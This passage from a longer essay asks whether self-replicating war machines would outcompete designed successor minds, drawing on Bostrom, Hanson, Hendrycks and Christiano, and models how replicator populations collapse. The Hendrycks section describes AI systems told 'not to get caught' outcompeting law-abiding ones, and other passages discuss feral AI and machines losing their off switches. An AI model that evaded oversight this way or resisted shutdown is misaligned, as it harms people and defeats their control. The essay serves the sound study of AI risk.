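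### Minds without the parts that people value

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He argues that a mind running on a computer could copy itself as fast as it could obtain hardware, so selection among such minds could be far faster than among people. The minds would differ in how many resources they devoted to things such as humour, love, play and art. If nobody controlled reproduction, those that devoted none would eventually make up nearly the whole population.

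Bostrom describes two ways this could happen. In one, minds work all the time and have no fun, because hobbies earn them nothing. In the other, they hand over one mental task after another to specialised programs that do it more cheaply, until nothing conscious is left, even though the resulting economy might be enormously complicated and productive.

Bostrom expects evolution to go on producing complex and intelligent systems, but worries that they will have no value. His argument therefore doesn't favour simple machines as such. This is a weaker claim than the sixth premise and easier to defend. Showing that simple machines beat clever ones would require showing that intelligence takes more resources than it helps a machine gain, while Bostrom needs this to be true only of consciousness and play.

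It is an open question whether simple replicators would outcompete designed minds. Evolution gave people a sense of humour and an enjoyment of music, so these traits presumably helped our ancestors or came along with something that did. Dancing well may have been a way to show good health, for instance. Bostrom replies that the future may offer more efficient ways to do the same job. A mind could let others inspect its program instead of dancing. Consciousness is harder to assess, because nobody knows what it contributes to thinking. Selection will keep it if it is an unavoidable part of some useful ability, but may well remove it if it is a by-product of the way brains happen to work.

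In the 1960s the American biologist Sol Spiegelman put the genetic material of a virus into a solution that contained the enzyme that copies it. He repeatedly moved a small sample to a fresh tube, which favoured the molecules that were copied fastest. After 74 transfers, the molecules had lost 83% of their length, including the parts needed to infect a cell. The essay *Technology will destroy human nature* compares these "monsters" to AI systems that don't have to respect human life and property. Such systems might defeat the ones that protect people, and then recycle human settlements for raw materials.

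Spiegelman's experiment also shows a limit of simple replicators. His molecules could lose most of their genes only because he supplied the enzyme and the building blocks. In an ordinary puddle they could not have copied themselves, while the complete virus could have gone on infecting bacteria. A replicator that lives on wrecked vehicles can likewise be simple as long as there are motors and chips to salvage, but when those parts run out it needs the abilities it had lost.

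### Colonists who never stop

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out a version for interstellar travel. His colonists send "seeds" from one star system to another. Each seed that lands safely builds a colony, which grows for a while and then launches seeds of its own. He assumes that:

- The colonists have different values, or their values can change.
- Each colony decides for itself how to spread.
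- Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so it goes to whoever arrives first.
- The process has gone on for long enough that the fastest colonists have reached the front.

Suppose a colony waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds, of which one in 100 will survive the trip. On average it founds ten new colonies. It could have left earlier with only 100 seeds and founded one, and its descendants would then have pulled ahead of everyone who waited. Hanson calls the average number of surviving seeds G. As long as G is greater than 1 at the front, some colonists can gain ground by hurrying, and whoever hurries becomes the new front. The process settles down when the front moves at the highest speed that still keeps G at 1. In symbols, if a generation covers a distance x in a time T, selection maximises

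x / T, subject to G ≥ 1.

The front therefore combines great growth with great waste, as each colony launches an enormous number of seeds and only one survives. Colonists put nearly all their effort into travelling. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a trip, making the seeds twice as penetrating raises that to one in a million, so colonists devote many resources to tougher seeds. A colony that stopped to build concert halls would fall behind. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves charcoal, with a few slow-burning trunks almost untouched. In his essay *The Great Filter*, he says that others come to outnumber colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long or choose not to replicate.

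Farmer and Belin's paper gives a small example of this, a computer model by Chris Langton in which a loop copies itself onto the squares around it. The resulting colony has a living fringe and a growing dead core, like a coral reef.

Colonists that fall behind the front could still survive, however. In March 1998 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested on a mailing list that the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders, and that the interior might be left relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that it would stay untouched for long, but said one would need a model to see. Another member of the list expected mutations to produce "squatters" that settled behind the front. Hanson found this plausible but had not modelled it. In the paper, he names slower waves of colonists with different values as perhaps his most serious omission. A second wave that set out from the same place at 79%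 of the first one's speed would cover about half the volume in the same time, because 0.79³ is about 0.49. Successor minds could do quite well in a slower wave if the first wave left them enough resources.

The result also depends on the number of generations. In Hanson's model, colonists hop between nearby stars, which gives selection many chances to act. *Space races* contrasts this with sending probes straight to distant galaxies, which would involve few generations and use limited resources. It suggests that competition might then lead to different strategies. Because the universe is expanding, the number of reachable galaxies is also finite, so there is a last generation of colonists, which has nobody left to race.

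Hanson's model assumes that nobody can enforce a claim, and on Earth this assumption matters most. The model would fit a battlefield full of wrecks fairly well after both armies have collapsed, since the scrap belongs to whichever machine gets there first, but it would not fit territory that somebody still defends.

### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to present-day AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competing companies and armies will accept fewer safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they will have no motive to cooperate with people.

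His main example involves rules that limit what an AI may do. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has every option that the first has and a few more. It will do at least as well and sometimes better, so other companies will copy it. A careful developer can't prevent this by building a kind AI, because somebody else will build a less kind one. A program can also copy and edit itself in minutes, while a human generation takes decades, so a great deal of selection could happen within one human lifetime.

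Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich criticised this reasoning in "The Selfish Machine?" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). They accept that AI systems, like dogs, meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. But breeders choose which dogs reproduce, and they have mostly chosen friendly and obedient ones. People likewise choose which AI systems to copy, and customers generally want systems that do as they are told. This kind of selection, which Boudry and Friederich call domestication, can favour docility even in a fiercely competitive market.

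The criticism is a good one for commercial AI, although customers select for systems that seem obedient. It is much less reassuring about war machines that nobody controls any longer. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that feral AI systems, reproducing without human supervision, could be gravely dangerous, and the fourth premise describes such systems. So Hendrycks's first premise is hardest to dispute, and his second applies best, once people no longer choose which systems are reproduced.

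Later work has looked for similar effects that don't depend on self-copying. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Kulveit and several co-authors argued that states and markets serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over those roles, governments and companies that neglected people might outcompete those that still bore the cost of looking after them, and humans could lose their influence without any AI system trying to seize power.

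### Does intelligence pay for itself?

The replies to the competition argument each change a number in the example. These are the results for successors who start 1,000 to 1 ahead unless the row gives another figure:

| Change to the example | Time until the replicators draw level |
| --- | --- |
| None | 130 years |
| Intelligence makes the successors as fast as the replicators | Never |
| The successors' values cost 1% of output instead of 8% | 1,000 years |
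| The successors copy the replicators' strategy for the first 100 years | 230 years |
| The successors start a million to one ahead | 260 years |
| The successors destroy an extra 3% of the replicators each year | 300 years |
| The successors destroy an extra 6% of the replicators each year | Never |

Intelligence could change the successors' doubling time. Computers need power and materials, so thinking would take resources away from replication. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest. If thinking took up 20% of the successors' resources, it would have to make the other 80% at least 25% more productive to avoid slowing growth (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). That seems a low bar. Engineers routinely find larger improvements, and a replicator that couldn't redesign itself would be stuck with its original design. If intelligence made the other 80%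 of resources 50% more productive, successors that would otherwise double every 12 months would double every 10.

The successors might also use their intelligence to win the war directly. In the example, the replicators gain on the successors by about 5.5% a year. If the successors could destroy a little over 5% of the replicators each year, beyond any losses of their own, the replicators would never catch up. People have done much better against some simple replicators. A worldwide vaccination campaign eradicated smallpox, which multiplied far faster than its victims. But smallpox was an unusually easy target because it could not redesign itself and lived only in people. Many other diseases persist, and the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population before anybody understood what caused it. Intelligence helped people fight disease mainly once they had the right knowledge,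 and successors facing an unfamiliar replicator might not have time to acquire it.

The clearest disadvantage of intelligence is its need for advanced chips. Successors would probably depend on a few chip plants and a large electricity grid, and a war between robot armies would likely wreck both. The simple machines could carry on with crude electronics and scrap. Without the chip plants and grid, the successors could not reproduce at all, which is far worse than their doubling time rising from 13 months to 14, and they would lose machines every year as their hardware wore out.

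This is a more plausible way for simple replicators to win than slow selection over 130 years. They only have to be better suited to a world they have helped to ruin, not more efficient in general. Successors could prepare by storing spare chips or keeping a copy of their industry somewhere out of reach. Both precautions take resources, but probably fewer than the successors would lose if the replicators won.

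### What values cost

In the example, the successors lose about 8% of their output because of their values, but nothing in the argument supports that figure. If the true loss were much smaller, selection would take correspondingly longer.

Storing values would add little to the cost of a machine. Suppose designers added one gigabyte to the 34 gigabytes that would describe NASA's lunar factory, to set out what the machines should do once they were no longer in danger. That would add about 3% to the memory, and if memory made up 1% of the cost of a machine, it would raise the total cost by 0.03%. By the formula T_r / c, simple replicators would then gain one doubling about every 3,400 years and would take about 34,000 years to build a lead of 1,000 to 1. Such a small advantage would hardly matter compared with accidents, such as which side found a rich ore deposit.

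Acting on values takes more resources, but successors can postpone much of it. They could behave exactly like their rivals until there was no territory left to win, then turn to music or philosophy. Waiting would put them at no disadvantage during the race, and afterwards they would own their share of whatever was left. In space, at least, such a race would end, because the number of reachable galaxies is finite.

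Instructing the machines to change once the race is over has two problems. They would have to recognise when it was over, and those that kept finding reasons to delay the change would keep growing at the expense of those that didn't. Good error correction would preserve the instruction through many generations, but it wouldn't help if the instruction was too vague to begin with. And if the machines could suffer, a long period of all-out competition might be very bad in itself.

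More importantly, a mind can postpone some values, such as a love of music, until the race is over, but it can't postpone an objection to killing people. Restraints of this kind apply during the race and rule out options that a rival still has, like the rule against breaking the law in Hendrycks's example. So even if holding good values is only a small handicap for successors, refusing to harm people may be a large one. That handicap would be almost nothing in empty space, where there is nobody to harm, but it could be much more than 8% on a crowded planet, where the nearest metal is in somebody's house.

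### Copying the rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers a more general reason why good values might not be a handicap. It is named after a type of argument about games, in which one player can always do as well as the other by using the other's strategy. Christiano imagines that AI systems with bad goals control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. He cites Jessica Taylor's argument that the people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems and as good at gaining influence. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much as the AI systems do, so people as a whole should end up with about 99%.

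In the example, this makes the two doubling times equal, so the successors keep their lead of 1,000 to 1 indefinitely. The argument is attractive because the successors can do whatever the replicators do, so no one needs to know the best strategy.

Christiano calls this an assumption in the title of his essay, and war machines give several reasons to doubt it. The successors have to be able to carry out the strategy. If the strategy is to live on scrap with very simple electronics, a large and delicate mind can't follow it and remain large and delicate. The successors also have to be willing. A replicator can make land uninhabitable to deny it to an enemy, but successors who wanted to keep people alive could not, because people would need the land. Finally, symmetry only gives each group an equal expected share of what remains after the fighting. If most of what existed is destroyed, even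 99% of the remainder may be very little, and the side that cares less about this destruction can threaten to cause it.

The successors could get round the first of these problems by staying in their protected data centres and building simple replicators of their own, as crude and quick as the enemy's. An intelligent side would probably do this, but it would put the successors in the position of the army that built the first self-replicating weapons. They would have the same reasons to weaken the off switch and face the same risk that their machines would one day stop obeying. They might manage this better than people had, since they would have more evidence of what can go wrong.

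### A head start and a single power

A larger lead by itself helps the successors surprisingly little, because the time the replicators need to catch up grows with the logarithm of the lead. Raising the lead from a thousand to one to a million to one only doubles that time, from 130 years to 260. The replicators might also start out ahead, if war broke out before people had finished building any successors or while there were only a few of them.

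A lead is worth much more if the successors use it to stop the race. A side that is 1,000 times larger should be able to hunt down its rivals, or at least keep them out of its territory. Bostrom's remedy is therefore a *singleton*, a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could be anything from a democratic world government to one dominant machine. It could allow competition but tax minds that only copied themselves and subsidise those that lived well, so that selection would favour the second kind. Bostrom thought that under some conditions such global coordination was the only possible remedy, and it would have to be in place before the minds that only copied themselves became too powerful to tax.

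Hanson (2008) agrees that coordination is important, though he is less inclined to predict it. He writes that the character of our descendants in space depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. He points out that coordination among living things is only local. Genes cooperate within a body and animals within a group, but they compete on larger scales.

Minds that can be copied might extend cooperation much further. A million copies of one mind could all have the same aims, and each might sacrifice itself for the rest as readily as a worker bee does. They would save the effort people spend watching one another. If successors could be organised like this, so could war machines, and less would be lost, since nobody values the machines' individuality. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns* gives a different reason to expect cooperation. An extra tonne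 of metal is worth less to someone who already has plenty, so fighting over material things becomes less attractive as societies grow richer. This seems right for beings that want to live well, but doubtful for a replicator, which can make as many copies from the thousandth tonne as from the first.

Assadi lists three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Strong agreements between states could do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could live as it liked without being conquered. If all three fail, he finds it hard to see what else would stop competition from deciding the outcome. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least the chance that all three fail. For example, if each had a 60% chance of failing, given that the ones before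 it had failed, the minimum would be about 22% (0.6³). These numbers are illustrative, and Assadi does not argue for any particular figure. He argues that a person has to be very confident about at least one of the three to dismiss the danger.

In a world that already contained hostile replicators, strong defence is the condition that would help successors most, because they would not have to persuade anyone to cooperate. It would not matter whether the successors doubled every 13 months or every 13 years, as long as nobody could take what they had. The replicators would fill the rest of the world but stay out of the successors' territory. That territory would be much easier to defend against large machines that took a year to copy themselves than against microscopic ones that took minutes.

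Assadi also argues that advanced AI might make a chosen future more stable than any in the past. Human values change partly because people die and their children disagree with them. AI systems need not die, they can use error correction to protect a detailed record of their values, and their owners may be able to restore an earlier version if their goals begin to drift. William MacAskill made a similar case in "Persistent Path-Dependence" (2025). These features would help successors stay as their makers intended, but they would help a war machine keep its aims just as well, so it matters a great deal which of them is in charge when values can be copied reliably.

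A single world power would also be dangerous. If its aims were bad, nothing outside it could correct them, and the attempt to create it might start the war it was supposed to prevent. Assadi accepts that trying to stop competition from eroding people's values might be hopeless or might increase other risks. An army that built self-replicating weapons to unite the world, for example, would be increasing other risks.

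### Replicators that think and minds that copy themselves

So far the contest has been between simple, quick replicators and wise, slow designed minds, but the two might not stay so different.

A replicator may become intelligent, as Farmer and Belin expected. If intelligence gives a net advantage in war, selection and redesign will both tend to produce more of it. The descendants of a robot tank could end up with minds better than ours. They would still not be successor minds as defined here, but they might satisfy some of the people who want successors. Faggella's two requirements are consciousness and the ability to go on developing, and a mind could meet both whatever its ancestors were. Someone who wanted human kindness to survive would have much less reason to be pleased. War might produce cooperation within each group of machines, but there is no obvious reason for it to extend to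 outsiders.

A successor mind would very probably replicate too. It would need spare copies in case of accidents, and more copies to settle new places or to fight. Once there were many copies and they began to differ, selection would act on them as well. Copies that cared a little less about what their makers valued might spread a little faster, so the successors could come to resemble the simple replicators even if they never lost a battle to them. Error correction would not prevent this if the minds were redesigning themselves.

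The sixth premise therefore depends less on war machines than it first appears to. In Bostrom's scenario, minds lose their consciousness through trade. Hanson's colonists use up the resources of the stars without fighting, and Hendrycks's AI systems start in ordinary offices. If these arguments are sound, any kind of competition endangers designed minds, including competition with one another. War makes the danger more immediate because it can put large numbers of uncontrolled replicators in the field before any successor exists, and it can destroy the industry that complicated minds need to run.

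## How a population of war machines could collapse

Replicators that had displaced every other kind of machine could still die out. They could run out of feedstock, lose supplies that only human industry provided, suffer from parasites and predators among themselves, or destroy one another in war. Nobody has seen this happen to self-copying machines in the field, so the evidence comes from equations, computer experiments and some science fiction. Whether a collapse would help people depends mostly on how much damage the machines had already done.

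### Running out of feedstock

Suppose that N machines live on a stock of scrap. F is the number of machines the remaining scrap would make, and nothing adds to it. A simple model is

dN/dt = aNF − mN

dF/dt = −aNF

The machines build copies at the rate aNF, which falls as scrap gets harder to find. The constant a measures how well they find and use scrap, and m is the rate at which they wear out.

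A machine lasts 1/m on average, so in its lifetime it makes R = aF₀/m copies at first, where F₀ is the original stock. The population grows until each machine makes only one copy in its lifetime, which happens when the stock has fallen to F₀/R. After that it shrinks, but the remaining machines go on using scrap. If the population started small, the share z of the stock that it uses before it dies out satisfies

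1 − z = e^(−Rz).

| Copies per lifetime at first | Feedstock left when numbers peak | Share of the feedstock in working machines at the peak | Feedstock never used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 30% | 6% |
| 5 | 20% | 48% | 0.7% |

If each machine at first makes three copies, their numbers peak when a third of the scrap is left, and the machines die out after using about 94% of it. Epidemiologists use the same equations, with infected people in place of machines and people who can still catch the disease in place of scrap. An epidemic usually ends before everyone has caught the disease, for the same reason that some scrap remains.

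For example, a population might start with 1,000 machines and enough scrap to build a million more. Each machine lasts three years on average. At first each builds one copy a year, so the population doubles about every year. It peaks at around 300,000 after 11 or 12 years and falls back to 1,000 by about year 35. The last machine stops around year 60.

Whether people survive depends on the machines' feedstock. If the machines consume only wrecks on an abandoned battlefield, people lose very little. If they consume all the steel in use, roughly 30 billion tonnes, people lose most of their tractors, pumps and railways, and many would starve. If they consume living matter, as in the grey goo scenario, the feedstock includes people and their crops.

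The population can persist if its feedstock is replenished. If new scrap for s machines arrives each year, the model has a steady state of s/m machines, in which copying just replaces losses. In the example, scrap for 50,000 machines a year would support about 150,000 of them indefinitely. A much smaller supply might not be enough. With scrap for 1,000 machines a year, the steady state is 3,000 machines, but after the first boom the stock of scrap would take more than 250 years to recover to the level at which numbers can grow again, and the last machine would have stopped long before then.

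The model also assumes that wrecked replicators never become raw material for new ones. This is doubtful because a wreck contains the materials a new replicator needs. If the machines could recover 90% of each wreck, then once scrap was scarce their numbers would halve only about every 21 years, and they could take centuries to disappear. They would never run out of metal if they could recover all of each wreck, or if they could use ordinary rock, since iron makes up about 5% of the Earth's crust.

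Scarcity may also favour durable machines over ones that copy themselves as often as possible. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* borrows a distinction from ecology between making as many offspring as possible, which works better while resources are plentiful, and putting resources into a few durable ones, which works better once the environment is full. If the replicators could shift to the second strategy, they would need less scrap. In the model, machines that last twice as long can maintain their numbers on half the stock.

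If the population of machines stopped growing because too little scrap metal was left, survivors would restore the supply by rebuilding their cities. If even one working replicator remained in a tunnel or a warehouse, the population could start growing again once enough metal was within its reach.

### Losing what only people could make

Joseph Kelleam's story "Rust" appeared in *Astounding Science-Fiction* in October 1939. Its characters are the last three robots on Earth, which *“Rust” by Joseph E. Kelleam* (Harris, 2021) describes as killing machines over twelve feet tall. Battle robots have already wiped out humanity, according to a summary by Telltale Books. The three robots try to design and build more of their kind before they corrode, but they fail, as Taylor and Dorin recount. Black Gate's *A Whole World of Metal Men?* attributes this failure to their makers, who were so preoccupied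 with war that they built robots that could kill but not create.

The idea had already appeared in print. Black Gate describes a 1937 American newspaper article in which robots banish people to reservations and islands. The secret of making robots dies with the last human, and the robots rust away. The Black Gate columnist finds it hard to believe that Kelleam hadn't read the article.

Kelleam's robots were never replicators, but a replicator without full closure could end the same way. Suppose 1,000 machines double every year and have a stockpile of processors for 100,000 copies. If none wear out before the stockpile is gone, they use it up in under seven years. If they then last another three years on average and can't reuse processors from wrecks, the last one stops about 35 years after the stockpile runs out. A stockpile ten times as large would add only about ten years in total, but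 the peak population would be ten times as large.

These times could be much longer in practice. Processors can outlast motors and bearings by decades, so machines that moved processors from wrecks into new bodies might keep going until the processors failed. Machines that could redesign themselves might also learn to manage with cruder electronics.

This is the most hopeful kind of collapse if people still run the factories, because they can cut off the supply, perhaps before the machines have spread far. The prospects are much worse if the war has destroyed the factories. The machine population will still collapse, but people will have lost the industry that made their fertiliser, medicines and water pumps.

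Unlike such machines, people can reproduce without a chip plant. Farming communities survived for thousands of years without modern industry. A few million people in places the machines seldom reached could plausibly outlast them, even if most of the world's population did not.

A collapse would be worse for people who had come to depend on the machines. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), which Taylor and Dorin also discuss, people live underground and a worldwide machine meets all their physical needs. Its mending apparatus falls into disrepair, and the civilisation ends with the machine. A country that used the same replicators to grow its food and defend its borders could suffer more if they collapsed than if they thrived.

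### Parasites

In this setting, a parasite is a machine that gets other machines to do part of its copying. For example, a robot without a furnace might have its parts cast in its neighbours' furnaces. It would be lighter and quicker to build than its neighbours, so its kind could spread at their expense. Parasites might become so common that no machines capable of copying were left.

The best evidence comes from Tierra, the computer world in which programs copy themselves and evolve. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) started it with a single 80-instruction program in a memory that could hold 60,000 instructions. This ancestor located its beginning and end, then copied itself one instruction at a time. When its descendants had filled about 80% of the memory, the system began deleting programs to make room, starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors.

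Parasites of 45 instructions usually appeared within the first few million instructions that Tierra carried out. A single altered bit could create one by changing the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The program then measured its own length as 45 and left the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring could not copy themselves alone, but Tierra let programs run one another's code, so they could use the copying routine of any complete program nearby.

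These parasites had an advantage where conditions favoured short programs, but when hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from a host's copying routine to reproduce. They died off, the hosts recovered, and the two populations kept rising and falling in cycles.

In other runs, the hosts evolved defences. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the original parasites, until parasites of 51 instructions evolved that could overcome this resistance. Another kind of host took over any parasite that used its copying routine and made it copy the host instead, which drove the parasites to extinction. Programs that could copy themselves only when they had similar neighbours then became common, and cheats as short as 27 instructions invaded them.

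The parasites seem to have helped some hosts survive. Ray ran a community of programs of 20 different lengths with mutation switched off. After 30 million instructions, only eight lengths remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's.

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray attributes the extinction of a few Tierra communities to mutation. Two collapsed shortly after their programs had grown from around 400 instructions to 700 or more with no reduction in the mutation rate, and another died when he raised the rate sharply. Communities also often died when mutations hit at least half of the programs in each generation. These populations appear to have been above the error threshold.

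Tierra therefore suggests that parasites are likely to appear wherever war machines can use one another's equipment, and that they can keep down the numbers of the original kind, but it gives little reason to expect them to wipe out the population. It is a poor guide to what would happen when materials are also running out, because it supplied every program with processing time and reused the memory of dead ones, so the programs could never exhaust their resources.

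### Predators

A predator would take whole machines apart and build copies of itself from the pieces. Some scientists have suggested that this is why we see no alien space probes, because mutated probes eat the others. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the idea with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for animals such as lynx and hares. For R prey and P predators at one star, his version is, apart from probes that travel between stars,

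dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

dP/dt = cPR − eP

Here b is the rate at which prey copy themselves, K is the number of prey the star system can support, d and c measure the effect of predation on each side, and e is the predators' death rate.

The predators' numbers hold steady when R = e/c. The number of prey that survive in the long run therefore depends on how efficiently the predators live off them, not on how fast the prey copy themselves. In Forgan's basic case, about 1,000 prey survive at a star that could support 20,000.

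Forgan then linked 500 stars and let probes travel between them. Depending on the settings, the populations cycled or settled at steady levels, but many prey always survived. He concluded that predators don't explain why we see no probes. To explain that, predators would have to eliminate nearly all the prey, because even one probe near the Sun would be a discovery. But on a battlefield, a 95% cut in the number of war machines could save a great many lives.

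The predator probes in Forgan's model starve without prey. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) argue in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* that real ones probably would not, because a probe that mutated into a predator would most likely still be able to use raw materials, as its ancestors did. When they add this to the equations, the predators drive the original probes to extinction and keep multiplying about as fast as the originals would have, so the total number of machines keeps growing. This could be worse for people than having no predators, because a line of machines that can no longer recognise its own kind may also have lost its off switch.

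Chen and colleagues want probes to keep spreading, so they advise designers to keep the system that finds materials separate from the one that recognises other probes. If the two are linked, a single fault is more likely to produce a predator that can consume only related probes, and the population will then rise and fall in cycles or level off. An arms controller who wanted replicators to limit their own numbers might link the two systems on purpose, although it would be hard to know in advance which faults would occur.

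Predators also have to work quickly. Keith Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), which argues that predators could not catch probes flying outwards, points out that predation must nearly match the prey's rate of reproduction to noticeably slow their growth. If a predator first appears when there are already a million prey, its descendants need many generations to catch up, unless they copy themselves much faster than the prey do.

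Extinction is more likely in a small, closed area. In another of Gause's experiments with *Paramecium*, a predatory microbe called *Didinium* ate them all and then starved. When he added sediment in which some *Paramecium* could hide, the predators starved first and the prey recovered. Equations that treat population as a continuous quantity tend to miss such extinctions, because they allow a population to fall to a tiny fraction of one animal and then recover. Chen and colleagues mention this weakness, which ecologists call the "atto-fox" problem. Predators might clear war machines from an island, but a continent full of tunnels and ruins offers the machines many more places to hide.

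### War between machine armies

Two armies of replicators might destroy each other. The engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple theory of such battles during the First World War. If A machines face B machines, and each destroys enemies at the same rate k, then

dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA,

which means that A² − B² stays constant throughout the battle. Equal armies wipe each other out, but the slightest inequality leaves a winner. If 10,000 machines fight 9,999 to the end, the larger side finishes with √(10,000² − 9,999²), or about 141. Doubling yearly, those 141 would be back to 10,000 in a little over six years.

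Lanchester's equations assume that every machine can find an enemy to shoot at, which makes them overstate how easily two armies can destroy each other. As the armies shrink, the survivors are further apart and meet less often. Once a machine typically has time to build a copy before an enemy finds it, numbers start to rise again. A long war could hold both populations down for decades without wiping out either one.

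Each war would also change the makeup of the population if the machines differed in ways their copies inherit. Suppose 1% of 10,000 machines tend to hide, and a war destroys 99% of the fighters but only half of the hiders. This leaves 99 fighters and 50 hiders, so hiders are now about a third of the population. If the survivors multiply back to 10,000 in the same proportions and fight another war like the first, hiders make up 96% of those left. The first war destroys 98.5% of the machines, and the second only about 83%. War can therefore make a population harder to wipe out, though this would not happen if error correction kept all the machines the same.

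The armies are more likely to destroy each other indirectly. If each side bombs the other's power supplies, scrap yards and stocks of processors, the robots on both sides may be unable to copy themselves, and the remaining ones will eventually wear out. Nuclear weapons could also destroy both armies at once, along with most of the people nearby.

Where the war is fought may matter more to people than its result. Armies of machines in a desert or on the Moon could destroy one another without much harm to anyone, but machines that need scrap have a reason to fight in and around cities, where there is most of it. Human armies have often stopped fighting when their leaders saw that the war was lost, but replicators that had outlived their commanders would have nobody to surrender for them.

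### Whether collapse would come in time

A collapse protects people only if it happens before the machines have done most of their damage, and in the feedstock model the damage comes early. The machines in the example use about 70% of their lifetime total of scrap before their numbers peak in the twelfth year, and the rest over the decades of decline that follow.

A quick collapse is not necessarily better. If the same machines doubled every 100 seconds and wore out correspondingly faster, the rise and fall would take about an hour and a half instead of 60 years. They would still use 94% of the feedstock, and people would have almost no time to respond. A collapse helps people if it leaves most of the feedstock untouched, which in this model happens when the machines make barely more than one copy each before they wear out.

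People would also recover more slowly than any machines that survived. If a war reduced both to a thousandth of their former numbers, machines that doubled yearly would return to full strength in about ten years. A human population growing at 2% a year, close to the highest global rate ever recorded, would need about 350 years. A partial collapse could therefore give people a few years to hunt down the remaining machines, but people would still be few and poorly equipped during that time.

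An army at war would try to remove most of the features that cause an early collapse, for the same reasons that it would weaken an off switch. It might still want its machines to die out after they had beaten the enemy, and it could design them to do so. This would help protect its own people, but the collapse would come too late for the enemy's people.
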